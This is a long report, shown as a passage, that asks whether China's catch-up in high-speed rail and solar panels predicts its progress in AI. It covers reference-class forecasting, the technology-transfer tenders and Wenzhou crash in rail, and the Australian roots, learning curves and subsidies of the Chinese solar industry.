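# What China's catch-up in earlier technologies predicts about Chinese AI

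## What is being compared, and why does it matter for AI?

Within a few decades, China went from buying and copying foreign technology to leading the world in high-speed rail, solar panels, electric vehicles and telecommunications equipment. Chinese industry has also worked for decades on advanced semiconductors, the chips that train and run the largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but it still trails in them. Commentators and AI researchers use this record to forecast what will happen in AI, where American companies have led. The "frontier" is the best performance anyone has reached in a technology at a given date. "Catch-up" means that a latecomer narrows its distance from that frontier, whether or not it goes on to lead.

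The common argument is that China will lead in AI because it now leads in rail, solar, cars and telecoms, where it was once behind and sceptics thought it could only copy. The Wire China, a business magazine, reasons similarly from online platforms and social media, where Chinese companies caught up with their American peers and passed them, and concludes that Chinese AI companies will probably do the same. Fortune (2024) ran a version based on industrial policy. It argues that Beijing can quickly steer public and private money into a growing sector, and that this made China a major power in clean energy and electric vehicles and should do the same in AI.

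Other writers propose a mechanism. Matthews (2025), in *The world should take the prospect of Chinese tech dominance seriously*, a comment for the British think tank Chatham House, argued that China gains an edge most easily in emerging fields with no clear leader, and gave electric vehicles and lithium batteries as the model. AI fits that condition rather badly, since American firms already led in large language models when Chinese firms began trying to catch up. Zhang, in *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage*, argues that overcapacity, which economists usually count as a weakness, helps China in AI. Local officials are rewarded for output, state banks keep lending, provinces duplicate each other's factories, and prices collapse. Cheap electric cars then reach the road in huge numbers. More than 60% of those sold in China have driver-assistance features, and every assisted mile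 yields data for autonomous driving. This is a good argument about AI in cars and drones, but it applies much less to AI that runs in data centres.

The claim predates the present boom. Laboure (2018) expected the Silicon Valleys of AI to be in China because the country adopts new technologies so fast. The Belfer Center (2021), a research centre at Harvard, contrasted the copycat software and imitation electronics of earlier years with China's later standing as a serious competitor, and Chow (2026), in *The AI industrial revolution*, draws much the same contrast. The argument appeals partly because its opponents have a poor record. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collects confident forecasts that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete in advanced AI. Those forecasts failed, but their failure shows only that China could compete, not that it will win.

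### Two predictions

People draw two predictions from the record and often confuse them. The overtaking prediction is that China will pass a US frontier that keeps moving. The independence prediction is that China would have reached advanced AI even with no US frontier to follow.

The overtaking and independence predictions need different evidence. Cases in which Chinese firms passed foreign rivals that were still improving would support the overtaking prediction. Cases in which China advanced a technology with nobody ahead of it would support the independence prediction. The famous industries provide little evidence of independence because each began with foreign products to buy, license or imitate. Chinese firms could have overtaken their foreign rivals and still have needed them to get started.

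A fast follower is a firm or country that lets others show what works, then reproduces it quickly and often more cheaply. Larks (2024), in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, reposted a thread in which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern applied the label to Chinese AI. The blogger Scott Alexander takes a similar view in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. A reply, Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, paraphrases him as holding that China pursues a "fast follow" strategy focused on applications. If they are right, the independence prediction is doubtful, because a fast follower needs a leader to copy. Campbell (2026), in *How China Caught Up on AI*, writes that policymakers in Beijing were aghast when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. This is a journalist's description, not a policy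 document, but it is consistent with a government reacting to someone else's advance.

The independence prediction matters because safety-motivated labs built the US frontier. These are AI developers whose founders gave the dangers of advanced AI as a reason for building it: OpenAI, Anthropic and, in part, DeepMind. They reasoned roughly that if somebody was going to build such systems, it should be people who took the risks seriously. Critics answer that these labs sped up the race they feared. If China would have developed such systems at about the same time anyway, much of that criticism no longer holds.

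Some of the critics come from the safety movement. In Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen quotes an exchange between Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace on the forum LessWrong. According to the exchange, ideas about AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and the effective altruism and rationality communities played a substantial role in the founding of all three labs and had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". Cowen took a more positive view of that influence. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj writes that safety-minded researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to turn a text predictor into a usable assistant. They also worked out early that performance rises predictably as models grow, which made it less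 risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run. henryaj concedes that all of this might have happened without them.

The label "safety-motivated" is contested. It refers to the reason founders gave, which may not have governed what they did afterwards. All three organisations have since built leading commercial systems in competition with one another. They have also fallen out over safety. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic did so because they were alarmed at OpenAI's pace. A reader who thinks the safety talk was mostly marketing can still use the label as a name for the three companies and ask what they changed.

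*Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that advocates of racing commonly say China would race whatever the United States did. This claim differs from the independence prediction because it is about what China will do now that its labs have American results to learn from. It could be true even if the independence prediction is false about the years before ChatGPT.

### Forecasting from a reference class

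Anyone who uses China's record in solar panels to predict its progress in AI is forecasting from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that their outcomes can help predict it. The best-known defence of this method is *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Forecasters take the "inside view" when they look only at the plan and details of the current case, and the "outside view" when they look at how similar cases turned out.

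The standard example comes from a team Kahneman led in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. As Kahneman tells it in *Beware the 'inside view'*, after about a year he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert replied that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. He had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate but had not connected it to the team's own project. The book took another eight years, and nobody ever used it.

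To use this method, a forecaster picks a class of similar cases, finds how often and how fast they succeeded, and adjusts that baseline for whatever is special about the new case. For Chinese AI, the baseline would come from earlier industries, and the adjustments from factors such as access to chips, talent and money. Kahneman says the accuracy of the forecast in his own story was a fluke. He claims only that the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies, if the forecaster has chosen the class properly.

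There is some experimental evidence that a reference class of analogies works better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) found this for private-equity investment decisions in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*. Their finding is a problem for much writing on China, because the common argument relies on a handful of familiar analogies.

The first difficulty is choosing a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with Chinese AI. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* explains that one event can fit several descriptions, and its probability can change with the description. Chinese AI is a state-backed Chinese industrial project, a description under which the precedents look strong. It is also a technology that depends on advanced chips, where the Chinese record is weak. And it is a foreign threat that worries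 Washington. *If the US slows down AI research won't China just get there* recalls how the Cold War "bomber gap" and "missile gap" led American officials to make policy based on Soviet advantages that did not exist. Statistics can't settle which description to use, because a forecaster needs some idea of similarity before counting anything, as *Multitudinous outside views* points out.

Kahneman advised forecasters to use more than one reference class and to think again if the classes disagree, according to Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting* (2023). He credited the advice to the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg. For China, the classes disagree. In Noahpinion's *China is winning the other tech race*, the economist Noah Smith describes a China that clearly dominates electric technology while the United States leads in AI. The same country produced both results in the same years,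 so the reference class has to be defined by more than nationality.

The other difficulty is the small number of cases. Adding advanced semiconductors, which China does not lead, to the four industries it came to lead gives four successes in five, or 80%. If these were five independent draws from one pool, the usual exact calculation would give a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to over 99%, which excludes very little. The true uncertainty is greater because the cases are not independent. They share a government, a banking system and a period of rapid growth. They were also not chosen at random. People think of rail and solar because they succeeded, and opinion pieces seldom mention industries in which China tried and stalled.

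Kahneman's expert had an easier comparison to make because he could draw on a fair number of teams all doing the same job. Trains, solar panels and telephone exchanges have less in common than those teams did, and AI may differ from each of these technologies more than they differ from one another. Some forecasters would therefore call the argument an analogy and reject the term "reference class" altogether. We can still learn from an analogy if we know why the earlier cases turned out as they did, but the number of successes alone is weak evidence.

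### What "caught up" means

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Four milestones help to keep them apart:

- Entry is the first serious domestic production or purchase of the technology.
- Home-market majority comes when Chinese firms supply more than half of what China buys.
- World-market lead comes when they sell more than the firms of any other country.
- Technical lead comes when the best product or process in the world is Chinese.

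In an invented example, a Chinese factory buys a Japanese licence to make industrial sewing machines and starts production, which counts as entry. By year eight, Chinese makers supply most of the machines that Chinese clothing factories buy. By year fourteen, they outsell everyone abroad, largely on price, but the fastest and most reliable machine still comes from Japan. In year twenty, a Chinese company brings out a better one. A journalist could truthfully write that China had "caught up" in year eight, fourteen or twenty, so reported catch-up times for the same industry could range from eight to twenty years. An industry may also go through these steps in a different order or never reach the last one.

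Cheap production, market share and technical originality therefore don't always go together. *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that China led world output in seven of ten advanced industries in 2020. But it finds that Chinese firms were mostly less innovative than the Western leaders, though catching up, in many cases extremely fast. It attributes part of the confusion to people using "innovative" to mean doing well in advanced industries even by copying, scoring high on inputs such as patents and research spending, or winning customers with products new to the world. Only the last meaning is close to a technical lead. The United States still led three industries, including information technology and information services, the category nearest to AI software, where it had 36.4% of world output.

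Market share still matters for the technical race because revenue from sales can fund research. ITIF gives the example of a hypothetical firm with $400,000 in fixed costs, such as research and tooling, and $10,000 in additional costs per unit. Its average cost is $14,000 per unit if it sells 100 units, but $15,333 if it sells 75. A rival that takes a quarter of the firm's sales therefore raises the firm's average cost and reduces the revenue that funds its next generation of products. This is one way a company that sells at low prices can come to make the best product. The effect is strongest where fixed costs are high, as they are in training large AI models.

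Measures of AI progress disagree in the same way. *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises Stanford University's annual survey of the field. China received over 74% of the world's AI patents in 2024, against 12% for the United States, and it leads in research publications and citations. But American private investment last year came to $258.9 billion, against China's $12.4 billion, and in March 2026 the best American model was still 2.7% ahead on a public ranking of model quality. The size of the gap between models also depends on the test. Smith quotes a report in *The Economist* that put the American lead at about four months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Headline writers can choose any of these figures. Patents in particular are an input, and a weak guide to who has the best system.

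The United States and China may have different goals for AI. Robin Li, who runs the Chinese search and AI company Baidu, told Campbell that he does not think much about artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches people across virtually all intellectual work. Baidu trains models to solve problems in its applications. *China's AI Strategy*, by the Chinese scholar Di, contrasts an American quest for a transcendent breakthrough with a future in which the world depends on cheap Chinese AI. China could bring about that future without ever holding the technical lead. Spreading a technology through an economy is slow, however, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Campbell also interviewed, thinks the United States is well placed to do it.

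The relevant milestone for the overtaking prediction is a technical lead in the most capable models. Market share is a separate and possibly easier goal. The independence prediction concerns an earlier stage: whether, and how soon, China would have made a serious entry into advanced AI without a foreign example to prompt it.

### The order of the questions

This report begins with dated histories of high-speed rail, solar panels, electric vehicles and batteries, and telecommunications equipment. It also covers advanced semiconductors, as a counterexample, and internet companies, whose product is closest to software. It then uses these histories to examine how long catching up took, counting the failures, and why some industries moved faster than others. To assess the prospects for overtaking, the next part measures how far Chinese AI is behind the US frontier and identifies the earlier industry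 it most resembles. The independence prediction, which concerns how Chinese AI would have fared without the safety-motivated labs, comes after that because it needs different cases, namely technologies that China advanced when no foreign country led. The report ends with what the precedents support and what evidence would settle the remaining questions.

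## How did China take the lead in high-speed rail?

China tried to build its own fast trains before it bought foreign ones. State planning began in the early 1990s, and officials wanted both a better domestic network and Chinese brands that could compete abroad, as Barrett explained in *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development* (2014). In the mid-1990s, the Ministry of Railways leased a train from the Swedish firm ADtranz to learn from it, but rising maintenance costs deterred the ministry from ordering more. Chinese manufacturers then built several prototypes. Only one, the Blue Arrow, went into regular service, and the manufacturers made just eight of these trains.

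The most ambitious prototype was the China Star, which the ministry began planning in 2001. It reached 321 km/h in trials, but according to ITIF's *Heading Off Track* (2021), it needed repairs more often than the international standard and its bearings overheated at top speed. Less than two years after the project began, the ministry called its core technology "immature" and shelved it.

The China Star's faults, including its hot bearings, were real but did not necessarily make the design hopeless. Liu Zhijun, who became railway minister in 2003, was in a hurry because passengers and freight were overwhelming the conventional lines. He proposed what he called a Great Leap Forward in railways. *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2016) describes his turn to foreign technology as abrupt. The China Star is therefore only weak evidence on whether China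 could have developed high-speed trains alone. Domestic engineers had fallen short after about a decade of work, but the ministry stopped waiting for them, so nobody knows how much longer they needed.

### The tenders of 2004 to 2006

The ministry considered buying a complete Japanese system, as Taiwan had done. That would not have built a Chinese train industry, and the network would have depended on one foreign country. In 2004 the ministry instead launched three tenders for about 200 trains. A foreign company could win only if it transferred technology to a Chinese manufacturer, and the trains had to carry the Chinese manufacturer's brand.

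The tendering ran until 2006, according to Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, and foreign bidders needed Chinese partners from the start. The ministry arranged the partnerships itself, according to Chan's 2025 *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. Kawasaki of Japan and Bombardier of Canada worked with the Sifang plant in Qingdao, Alstom of France with a plant in Changchun, and Siemens of Germany with one in Tangshan. Each Chinese partner belonged to one of two state-owned groups, which later merged to form CRRC, now the world's largest train maker.

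Kawasaki's contract shows how the transfer worked. The company built the first three trains in Japan and shipped the next six as kits for Sifang to assemble. It then helped Sifang build 51 more in China, found and trained local component suppliers, and took dozens of Chinese engineers to Japan. Its consortium's share of the first orders was about $800 million. Lin and colleagues valued the technology transferred to Sifang at 600 million yuan, or roughly $100 million.

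Alstom agreed to a similar sequence, with three trains delivered finished, six as kits and 51 built in China. The ministry then dropped the kit stage and told the company to have four of those six trains made in China. Alstom trained over 500 people and handed over more than 25,000 documents. Siemens won nothing in the first round, but by 2006 it too had transferred the technology for a complete train.

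Most of this detail comes from ITIF, which campaigns against Chinese industrial policy and regards the terms as a breach of World Trade Organization rules. Chan, who is less hostile, agrees with ITIF on what the terms were and calls the deal a Faustian bargain, in which foreign firms made short-term profits and trained their future competitors.

### Why one buyer could dictate the terms

Four experienced companies had the technology China wanted, and together they could have withheld it. An invented example shows why they didn't. Suppose the Chinese orders are worth 40 in profit, shared equally among the firms that agree to transfer their technology. Suppose also that once any firm agrees, a new Chinese competitor will emerge and eventually cost each of the four firms 15. If all four refuse, none of them gains or loses anything. A firm that accepts alone gains 25 after that loss. If the other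 three accept, the fourth loses 15 by refusing but only 5 by accepting, because it earns 10 from the orders. Each firm does better by accepting, whatever the others do, so all four accept and each loses 5, although they would have lost nothing by refusing together.

The Chinese ministry had this leverage because it bought trains for the whole country and foreign train makers had few alternatives abroad. ITIF counts only 19 open high-speed tenders outside China, Japan and South Korea between 2008 and about 2020. If independent railways had bought separately, a company that refused to share its technology with one could have sold trains to another, and no single order would have been large enough to justify creating a rival. Each railway would also have had little reason to ask for the technology, since most of the benefit of a national train industry would have gone to others.

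The companies' behaviour fits this account. Executives at Siemens and Kawasaki feared their competitors would sign if they did not. Central Japan Railway stayed out. Its chairman at the time, Yoshiyuki Kasai, said the Chinese side "wanted all the technology to be transferred for free". The refusal made little difference, because Kawasaki's consortium was willing to sell Japanese bullet-train technology anyway.

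The companies also underestimated how quickly Chinese firms would become serious competitors. Some executives thought it would take many years, perhaps decades. If the companies had expected it within six or seven years, they might have asked for a higher price, though they would still have had the same reasons to sign.

### What changed hands

The contracts normally covered blueprints, manufacturing instructions, training and joint design work to adapt a foreign train to Chinese conditions. They did not cover the principles behind the design or the data that supported them. In the words of Lin and colleagues, Chinese engineers learned "the how but not the why" of building trains, so they had to reverse-engineer a design before they could change it much.

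The ministry also bought technology for advanced components, including brakes, traction motors and pantographs (the arms that collect current from the overhead wire), from suppliers such as Mitsubishi, Hitachi and ABB. Toshiba's contract with a plant in Dalian included drive controls and computer network controls. But buying the technology did not guarantee that Chinese firms would master it. In 2010 foreign companies were still importing the most sophisticated parts, among them traction motors and signalling systems. According to Rhodium Group, Chinese firms broke foreign companies' hold on high-speed brakes only after 2015. At least one Chinese manufacturer acquired expertise by buying a majority stake in a foreign company. In 2008 a subsidiary of what became CRRC bought 75% of Dynex, a British maker of the power switches that very fast trains need.

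To work out why the imported designs worked, the government enlisted 25 universities, 11 research institutes and 51 national laboratories and engineering centres. In 2008 the railway and science ministries agreed to develop trains for 350 km/h or more, while the imported technology was meant for 250 km/h.

Lin and colleagues tested whether the transfer led to new inventions. They compared Chinese patents before and after 2004, both in the technologies China had imported and in other technologies, and did so separately for the 25 cities where the two state groups had plants and for the remaining cities. In the cities with plants, patents in the imported technologies grew about 6.1-fold on average between 2004 and 2010, and other patents grew 3.6-fold. In the remaining cities, the figures were 4.5-fold and 3.5-fold. Dividing 6.1 by 3.6 removes the effect of anything that raised all patenting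 in the cities with plants. Dividing the result by the same ratio for the remaining cities removes the effect of anything that raised rail-related patenting everywhere. This leaves an increase of about a third. Their full estimate, which uses more years and allows cities and technologies to have their own trends, is 42%.

The effect fell to 20% when the economists left out the state groups' subsidiaries and the ministry's certified suppliers, so knowledge seems to have spread beyond the railway industry. It spread almost only in cities whose universities had already patented in related fields. As a check, the economists ran 100 trials that treated randomly chosen technologies as the imported ones. Only 3 showed a significant increase, about what chance would produce. The published version, *Does foreign technology transfer spur domestic innovation?* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2021), also reports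 faster growth in productivity and revenue among nearby firms.

The 20% is the safer number because the plants that received the technology also received enormous orders for trains, which would have encouraged them to patent anyway. Many of the extra patents were also modest. Utility models, which protect changes to a product's shape or structure, rose 38%, while full invention patents rose 27%. The comparison is with Chinese cities and technologies that the transfer did not reach, so it cannot show what would have happened if the ministry had spent the same money on improving the China Star.

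### From market share to the record-breaking trains

Chinese manufacturers won most of their home market within five years of the 2004 technology purchase. By 2009 they had about 85% of it, according to Rhodium Group. In press figures collected by ITIF, foreign companies' share fell from about 70% of a $6.3 billion market in 2002 to 15–20% of a $23 billion market in 2010. Foreign companies' sales hardly changed in dollar terms, while Chinese firms captured the growth.

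Chinese companies made most of the sales but still relied heavily on foreign technology. In 2010, foreign executives estimated that roughly 90% of the high-speed technology in use in China came from foreign partners or foreign equipment. They had a reason to overstate the share, but the trains of that time were clearly based on foreign designs.

Chinese firms took the lead in the world market around 2010 by supplying their home market. China has bought about three-quarters of the world's high-speed trains in recent years, and CRRC and its predecessors made between two-thirds and three-quarters of all deliveries in the decade to 2020. China exported less than the European Union, with about €2.1 billion of rail vehicles of all kinds in 2017 against nearly €4.8 billion. Chinese firms had won a protected home market that made up most of the world market, but they had yet to show that they could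 beat Alstom or Siemens where buyers had a free choice.

The dispute over originality began with the CRH380A, which entered service in 2010. Its maker, Sifang, had previously built a version of Kawasaki's train under license, but Chinese officials presented the CRH380A as wholly their own. Luo Bin, an engineer at Sifang, said his firm had "digested" the Japanese technology within two years and that the new train had nothing to do with the Shinkansen, the Japanese bullet train. A ministry spokesman said many of the Chinese railway's technical indicators were far better than the Shinkansen's.

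Kawasaki disagreed publicly, which was unusual for a company that hoped for more Chinese orders. Some of its executives said that most of the trains then running in China were almost the same as the Japanese original, apart from paint, interior trim and a stronger propulsion system. The company also said that its contracts allowed China to use the technology only at home. The dispute took on commercial importance in June 2011, when China announced that it had filed 21 international patent applications building on Kawasaki's technology. Kawasaki's former chairman threatened to sue, but as of 2021 no foreign train maker was reported to have taken such a case to court.

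The most damaging testimony came from Zhou Yimin, a former deputy director of the ministry's high-speed department, who said in an interview published that same month that the essential technology was foreign. He said the newer trains went faster by "eating into the safety tolerances" of the originals. He thought they should not exceed 300 km/h, but Liu's ministry had run them at up to 350. Liu had lost his post by then, which made him easier to criticise. Still, Zhou knew the programme from inside, and Alstom similarly complained that the ministry had run Alstom trains at 250 km/h instead of the recommended 200 and skipped maintenance, which led to technical trouble.

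### The Wenzhou crash

In July 2011 two high-speed trains, one based on a Kawasaki design and the other on a Bombardier design, collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Critics took the crash as proof that China had moved too fast. ITIF concluded that the country had lacked either the management or the technical skill to build a system to international safety standards.

Collisions are mainly failures of signalling and traffic control, which should keep trains apart, so the crash doesn't confirm Zhou's warning about the trains themselves. China had acquired a complete rolling-stock industry in a few years, but the crash shows that safe operation also depends on control systems, maintenance and staff who know when to stop the traffic. Much of this requires tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and can't get from blueprints.

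China kept building but became more careful about speed. Trains between Beijing and Shanghai returned to 350 km/h only in September 2017, with a monitoring system that slows them automatically in an emergency, as Fortune (2017) reported.

### Fuxing and the CR450

The trains that run at this speed belong to the Fuxing family, named in June 2017. Chinese officials say that Fuxing uses entirely Chinese technology. Outsiders have been more cautious, and Chan writes of models that China "claims" as indigenous. But the technical lead depends more on performance than on where the technology came from, and the Fuxing trains were ahead on speed. The new Shinkansen model that Japan introduced in 2020 has a top speed of 300 km/h. Japan has tested another train at up to 360 km/h, but planned to bring it into service only after 2030.

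Measured by speed, Chinese firms took the technical lead in 2017, thirteen years after the tenders, from rivals that were still improving. But speed is a narrow measure. In 2019 CRRC reportedly had no high-speed train that met the European Union's technical standards, and in 2021 ITIF still judged it less innovative than its European and Japanese competitors. By 2024, though, the Office of Senator Marco Rubio, which like ITIF had no wish to flatter Beijing, concluded in *The World China Made* that China could credibly claim world leadership in high-speed rail.

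The next train, the CR450, should widen the gap in speed. Its makers finished two prototypes at the end of 2024, and one reached 453 km/h in trials, according to CRRC's *CR450 Sets New Speed Records During Operational Evaluation* (2025). It should run at about 400 km/h in service. The state railway operator says China owns all the intellectual property in the train, and China Daily (2026) lists wheelsets, pantographs and high-voltage cable terminals among the parts that Chinese firms developed. In March 2026 the operator expected to finish the tests and settle the design within the year, as Luo reported in *China's CR450 high-speed train moves a step closer to commercial operation* (2026). By August the prototypes had completed the required 600,000 km of testing, according to Caixin's *China Takes World’s Fastest Train One Step Closer to Market* (2026), but the CR450 still had to pass final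 inspection and certification before it could carry paying passengers.

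## How did China take the lead in solar panels?

Nobody in Beijing chose solar panels the way China's railway ministry chose high-speed trains and bought the technology for them. Chinese factories had made a few panels since the late 1960s, first for the space programme and later for remote villages, but in 1998 they could produce less than 2.3 megawatts (MW) a year, under 1% of the world total. Binz and Diaz Anadon (2016), in *Transplanting clean-tech paths from elsewhere*, report that government think tanks then considered solar power too expensive, and some doubted that Chinese manufacturers could compete with established firms in Japan, the United States and Europe. Within ten years, China was making more solar cells than any other country. The case therefore fits poorly with the argument that China wins because Beijing can steer money into a chosen sector.

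### From Australia to Wuxi

Much of the technology came from Australia, through people who had studied and worked there. Martin Green ran a solar laboratory at the University of New South Wales and invented the PERC cell, a design manufacturers later adopted worldwide. Shi Zhengrong was his twelfth doctoral student, according to *From lab to global industry*, published by the Australian research centre ACAP. Shi then became deputy research director of Pacific Solar, a company that grew out of the university's work.

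In 2001 Shi went back to China to start his own company, Suntech. Shanghai, Dalian and Hangzhou turned him down. The city government of Wuxi, near Shanghai, hesitated and then raised $6 million from seven local enterprises. Shi contributed his know-how and $400,000 of his savings, and received 25% of the company.

*Revisiting the history books* (Green, 2016) explains how Suntech managed on a tiny budget. One co-founder, Ted Szpitalak, had equipped the university's laboratories since the 1980s, largely with second-hand machines. Stuart Wenham, another Australian, visited for a week or two at a time to adjust the process and train the engineers, using software that simulated a production line. The first line, with a capacity of 10 MW a year, produced cells fit for sale in August 2002, and Suntech was profitable by the end of the year. It reported capital spending of $2.5 million for 2002 and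 2003. The German company SolarWorld, which opened its first cell line a week after Suntech, reported spending €40 million on a line three times the size.

Suntech's founders had spent years in the laboratory and brought their tacit knowledge with them, whereas Chinese railway engineers had received designs without the reasoning behind them. Suntech's staff soon took this knowledge to competitors. The rest of the founding team left to help start a rival, Sunergy, in 2004, and some of them moved on to another, JA Solar, in 2005. Researchers at Tsinghua University call Suntech the "root firm" of the Chinese industry and compare it with Fairchild, the chip company from which much of Silicon Valley grew.

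Green taught several of the people he credits, so he has a reason to stress Australia's role. Two of the four pioneering companies, Yingli and Trina, were older than Suntech, and their founders came from other businesses (detergents, in Trina's case). But these firms also recruited abroad. De la Tour, Glachant and Ménière's *Innovation and international technology transfer* (2010), based partly on interviews with Chinese solar companies, reports that 61% of board members at the three largest had studied or worked in other countries. Skilled people were so scarce that the nine biggest firms agreed not to hire them from one another.

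### Buying a factory

Companies that entered later could buy much of the knowledge Suntech's founders had needed, in the form of turnkey production lines. A turnkey line is a complete set of machines that a toolmaker installs and gets running, usually with training for the buyer's engineers. De la Tour and colleagues rank buying manufacturing equipment, especially turnkey lines, as the most important way solar technology reached China.

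That ranking applies to the boom more than to the pioneers. Green says Suntech's founders patched together their early lines themselves. SolarWorld's purchase shows turnkey cell lines existed in 2002, but its line cost several times Suntech's starting capital. According to Binz and Diaz Anadon, lines that automated the whole process, from slicing silicon into wafers to assembling panels, came onto the market only after 2006.

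The machines made entry quick because they contained much of the process knowledge. A newcomer only had to learn how to run the equipment and keep it running. In 2009, 15 firms around the world offered complete production lines for cells and 26 offered them for panels, so a buyer refused by one toolmaker could go to another. Toolmakers also had little reason to refuse, since every new cell maker was a potential customer. Kawasaki and Siemens, by contrast, had to fear that their Chinese partners would one day compete with them in selling trains. Chinese solar firms needed no technology-transfer clause and hardly any licences. They also improved on what they bought, replacing some machines with cheaper labour, and toolmakers passed lessons from one customer to the next.

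But anyone else could buy the same machines, so profits were thin. In 2007, cell and panel makers earned only 18% of the profit in the supply chain. The rest went to the earlier stages, which purify silicon and turn it into wafers. China made just 2.5% of the world's purified silicon that year. The basic chemistry had been public for decades, but doing it cheaply required precise control of many reactions, and the American, German and Japanese producers kept their methods secret. Few toolmakers sold equipment for these stages, so China couldn't buy the knowledge in a machine as it had for cells and panels, where it was already a leader.

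### German customers and American investors

Chinese factories also needed buyers, and China had few. Germany introduced a feed-in tariff in 2000, which required electricity suppliers to buy solar power at a guaranteed price high enough to make panels worth installing. Japan and Spain also subsidised demand. Shi told pv magazine (2023) that Suntech was the first Chinese company to obtain the certificate needed to export panels to Europe. Germany accounted for 19% of Suntech's sales in 2003 and 72% in 2004.

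American investors paid for much of China's solar expansion. Suntech raised $396.5 million on the New York Stock Exchange in 2005, and China's ten leading solar manufacturers raised about $7 billion on American exchanges between 2005 and 2010. According to Green, China's capacity to make solar cells grew from less than 300 MW to more than 30,000 MW over the same years.

China took the lead in the world solar market five or six years after Suntech started its first production line in 2002. Rhodium Group puts the country's share of world cell output in 2008 at 40%, while de la Tour and colleagues put it at just over a third. China's share rose from 14% in 2006 to 60% in 2013, according to ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation in the Global Solar Photovoltaics Industry* (2020). It passed 80% in 2021.

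Whether Chinese firms held most of their home market matters little for solar panels, because China accounted for only about 2% of world demand in 2009. Gallagher (2018) contrasts the solar industry's history with the usual strategy for an infant industry, in which firms grow under protection at home and export once they are competitive. Chinese train makers followed that strategy, but Chinese solar firms had to satisfy German customers from the start. The solar firms' market share in 2008 is therefore better evidence of their competitiveness than the train makers' share of world deliveries in 2010 was of theirs.

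### The learning curve

In many industries, the cost of a unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output, the total ever produced, doubles. Economists call this a learning curve and write it as

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

where a is the cost of the first unit and b determines how steeply costs fall. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). For a 20% fall per doubling, 2^(−b) must equal 0.8, which makes b about 0.32.

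Suppose panels cost $4 per watt when the world has made 1 gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) of them, and each doubling of that total cuts the cost by 20%. They cost $3.20 at 2 GW, $2.56 at 4 GW and $2.05 at 8 GW. After ten doublings, at 1,024 GW, they cost about $0.43, a fall of 89%. Each doubling saves less money per watt than the one before, and costs fall quickly only while the total keeps doubling quickly.

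Between 2004 and 2019, the world's installed solar capacity grew 173-fold and the price of panels fell by 91%, according to *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025). Capacity therefore doubled about 7.4 times, and the price fell by roughly 28% with each doubling. This figure may overstate how much manufacturers learned to make panels at lower cost, because they were also cutting their profit margins for part of the period.

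The solar pioneers' head start on the learning curve was worth little because the market grew so fast. In the output figures that Binz and Diaz Anadon collected, about 93% of panel production between 1995 and 2010 came after 2004, so a company that entered in 2005 had missed very little of it. Experience also spread between firms through toolmakers and workers who changed jobs, so latecomers didn't have to gain all of it themselves.

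### Glut, bankruptcies and the rest of the supply chain

Suntech's stock market listing made Shi a billionaire, and local officials took notice. Their promotions depended on local growth, and they offered would-be solar manufacturers cheap land, cheap electricity and seed money. Subsidiaries of large state-owned companies also invested, including Tianwei New Energy ($1.5 billion) and Guodian Solar ($1.2 billion).

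The 2008 financial crisis had weakened demand abroad, and European governments were scaling back their subsidies. Spending on solar factory equipment peaked in 2011, when the industry could already make far more panels than it could sell at a profit. The United States and the European Union then put anti-dumping tariffs on Chinese panels. Tianwei and Guodian left the solar business after massive losses. Suntech went bankrupt, and LDK, another early leader, followed in 2014.

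The central government responded by creating a home market. After 2008 it subsidised installation, and state development banks lent heavily to struggling manufacturers. In 2023 China installed 217 GW of solar capacity, about as much as the rest of the world combined.

Chinese firms also moved into the stages they had missed. The state had begun a research effort on silicon purification in 2002, and private applicants filed less than 40% of Chinese solar patents in the field, compared with about 85% in industrialised countries. Hundreds of companies tried to make purified silicon between 2006 and 2012. The analyst Jenny Chase told the writer Shi Weijun that most went bankrupt, but that a few, including Tongwei and Daqo, learned to make it well enough. Those few removed the bottleneck. An opinion piece in Domino Theory, which treats solar as a warning for American AI, puts China's share of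 the whole supply chain at around 80%.

### What the city subsidies achieved

Banares-Sanchez and colleagues have made the most careful attempt to measure the subsidies' effects. They read China's published solar regulations and found 78 city-level policies with a stated financial subsidy. By 2020, 43 of 358 cities had adopted at least one. Some policies paid for installing panels, some for producing them, and some for both research and production. The researchers then tracked 1,718 solar manufacturers from 2004 to 2020.

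Cities with a promising solar industry may have been more likely to subsidise it, so simply comparing subsidised and unsubsidised cities would be misleading. The economists instead used synthetic difference-in-differences. They compared each group of cities that adopted a subsidy in the same year with a weighted average of cities that never did, choosing the weights so that the two had followed similar paths beforehand. They took the gap that opened afterwards as the effect of the subsidy.

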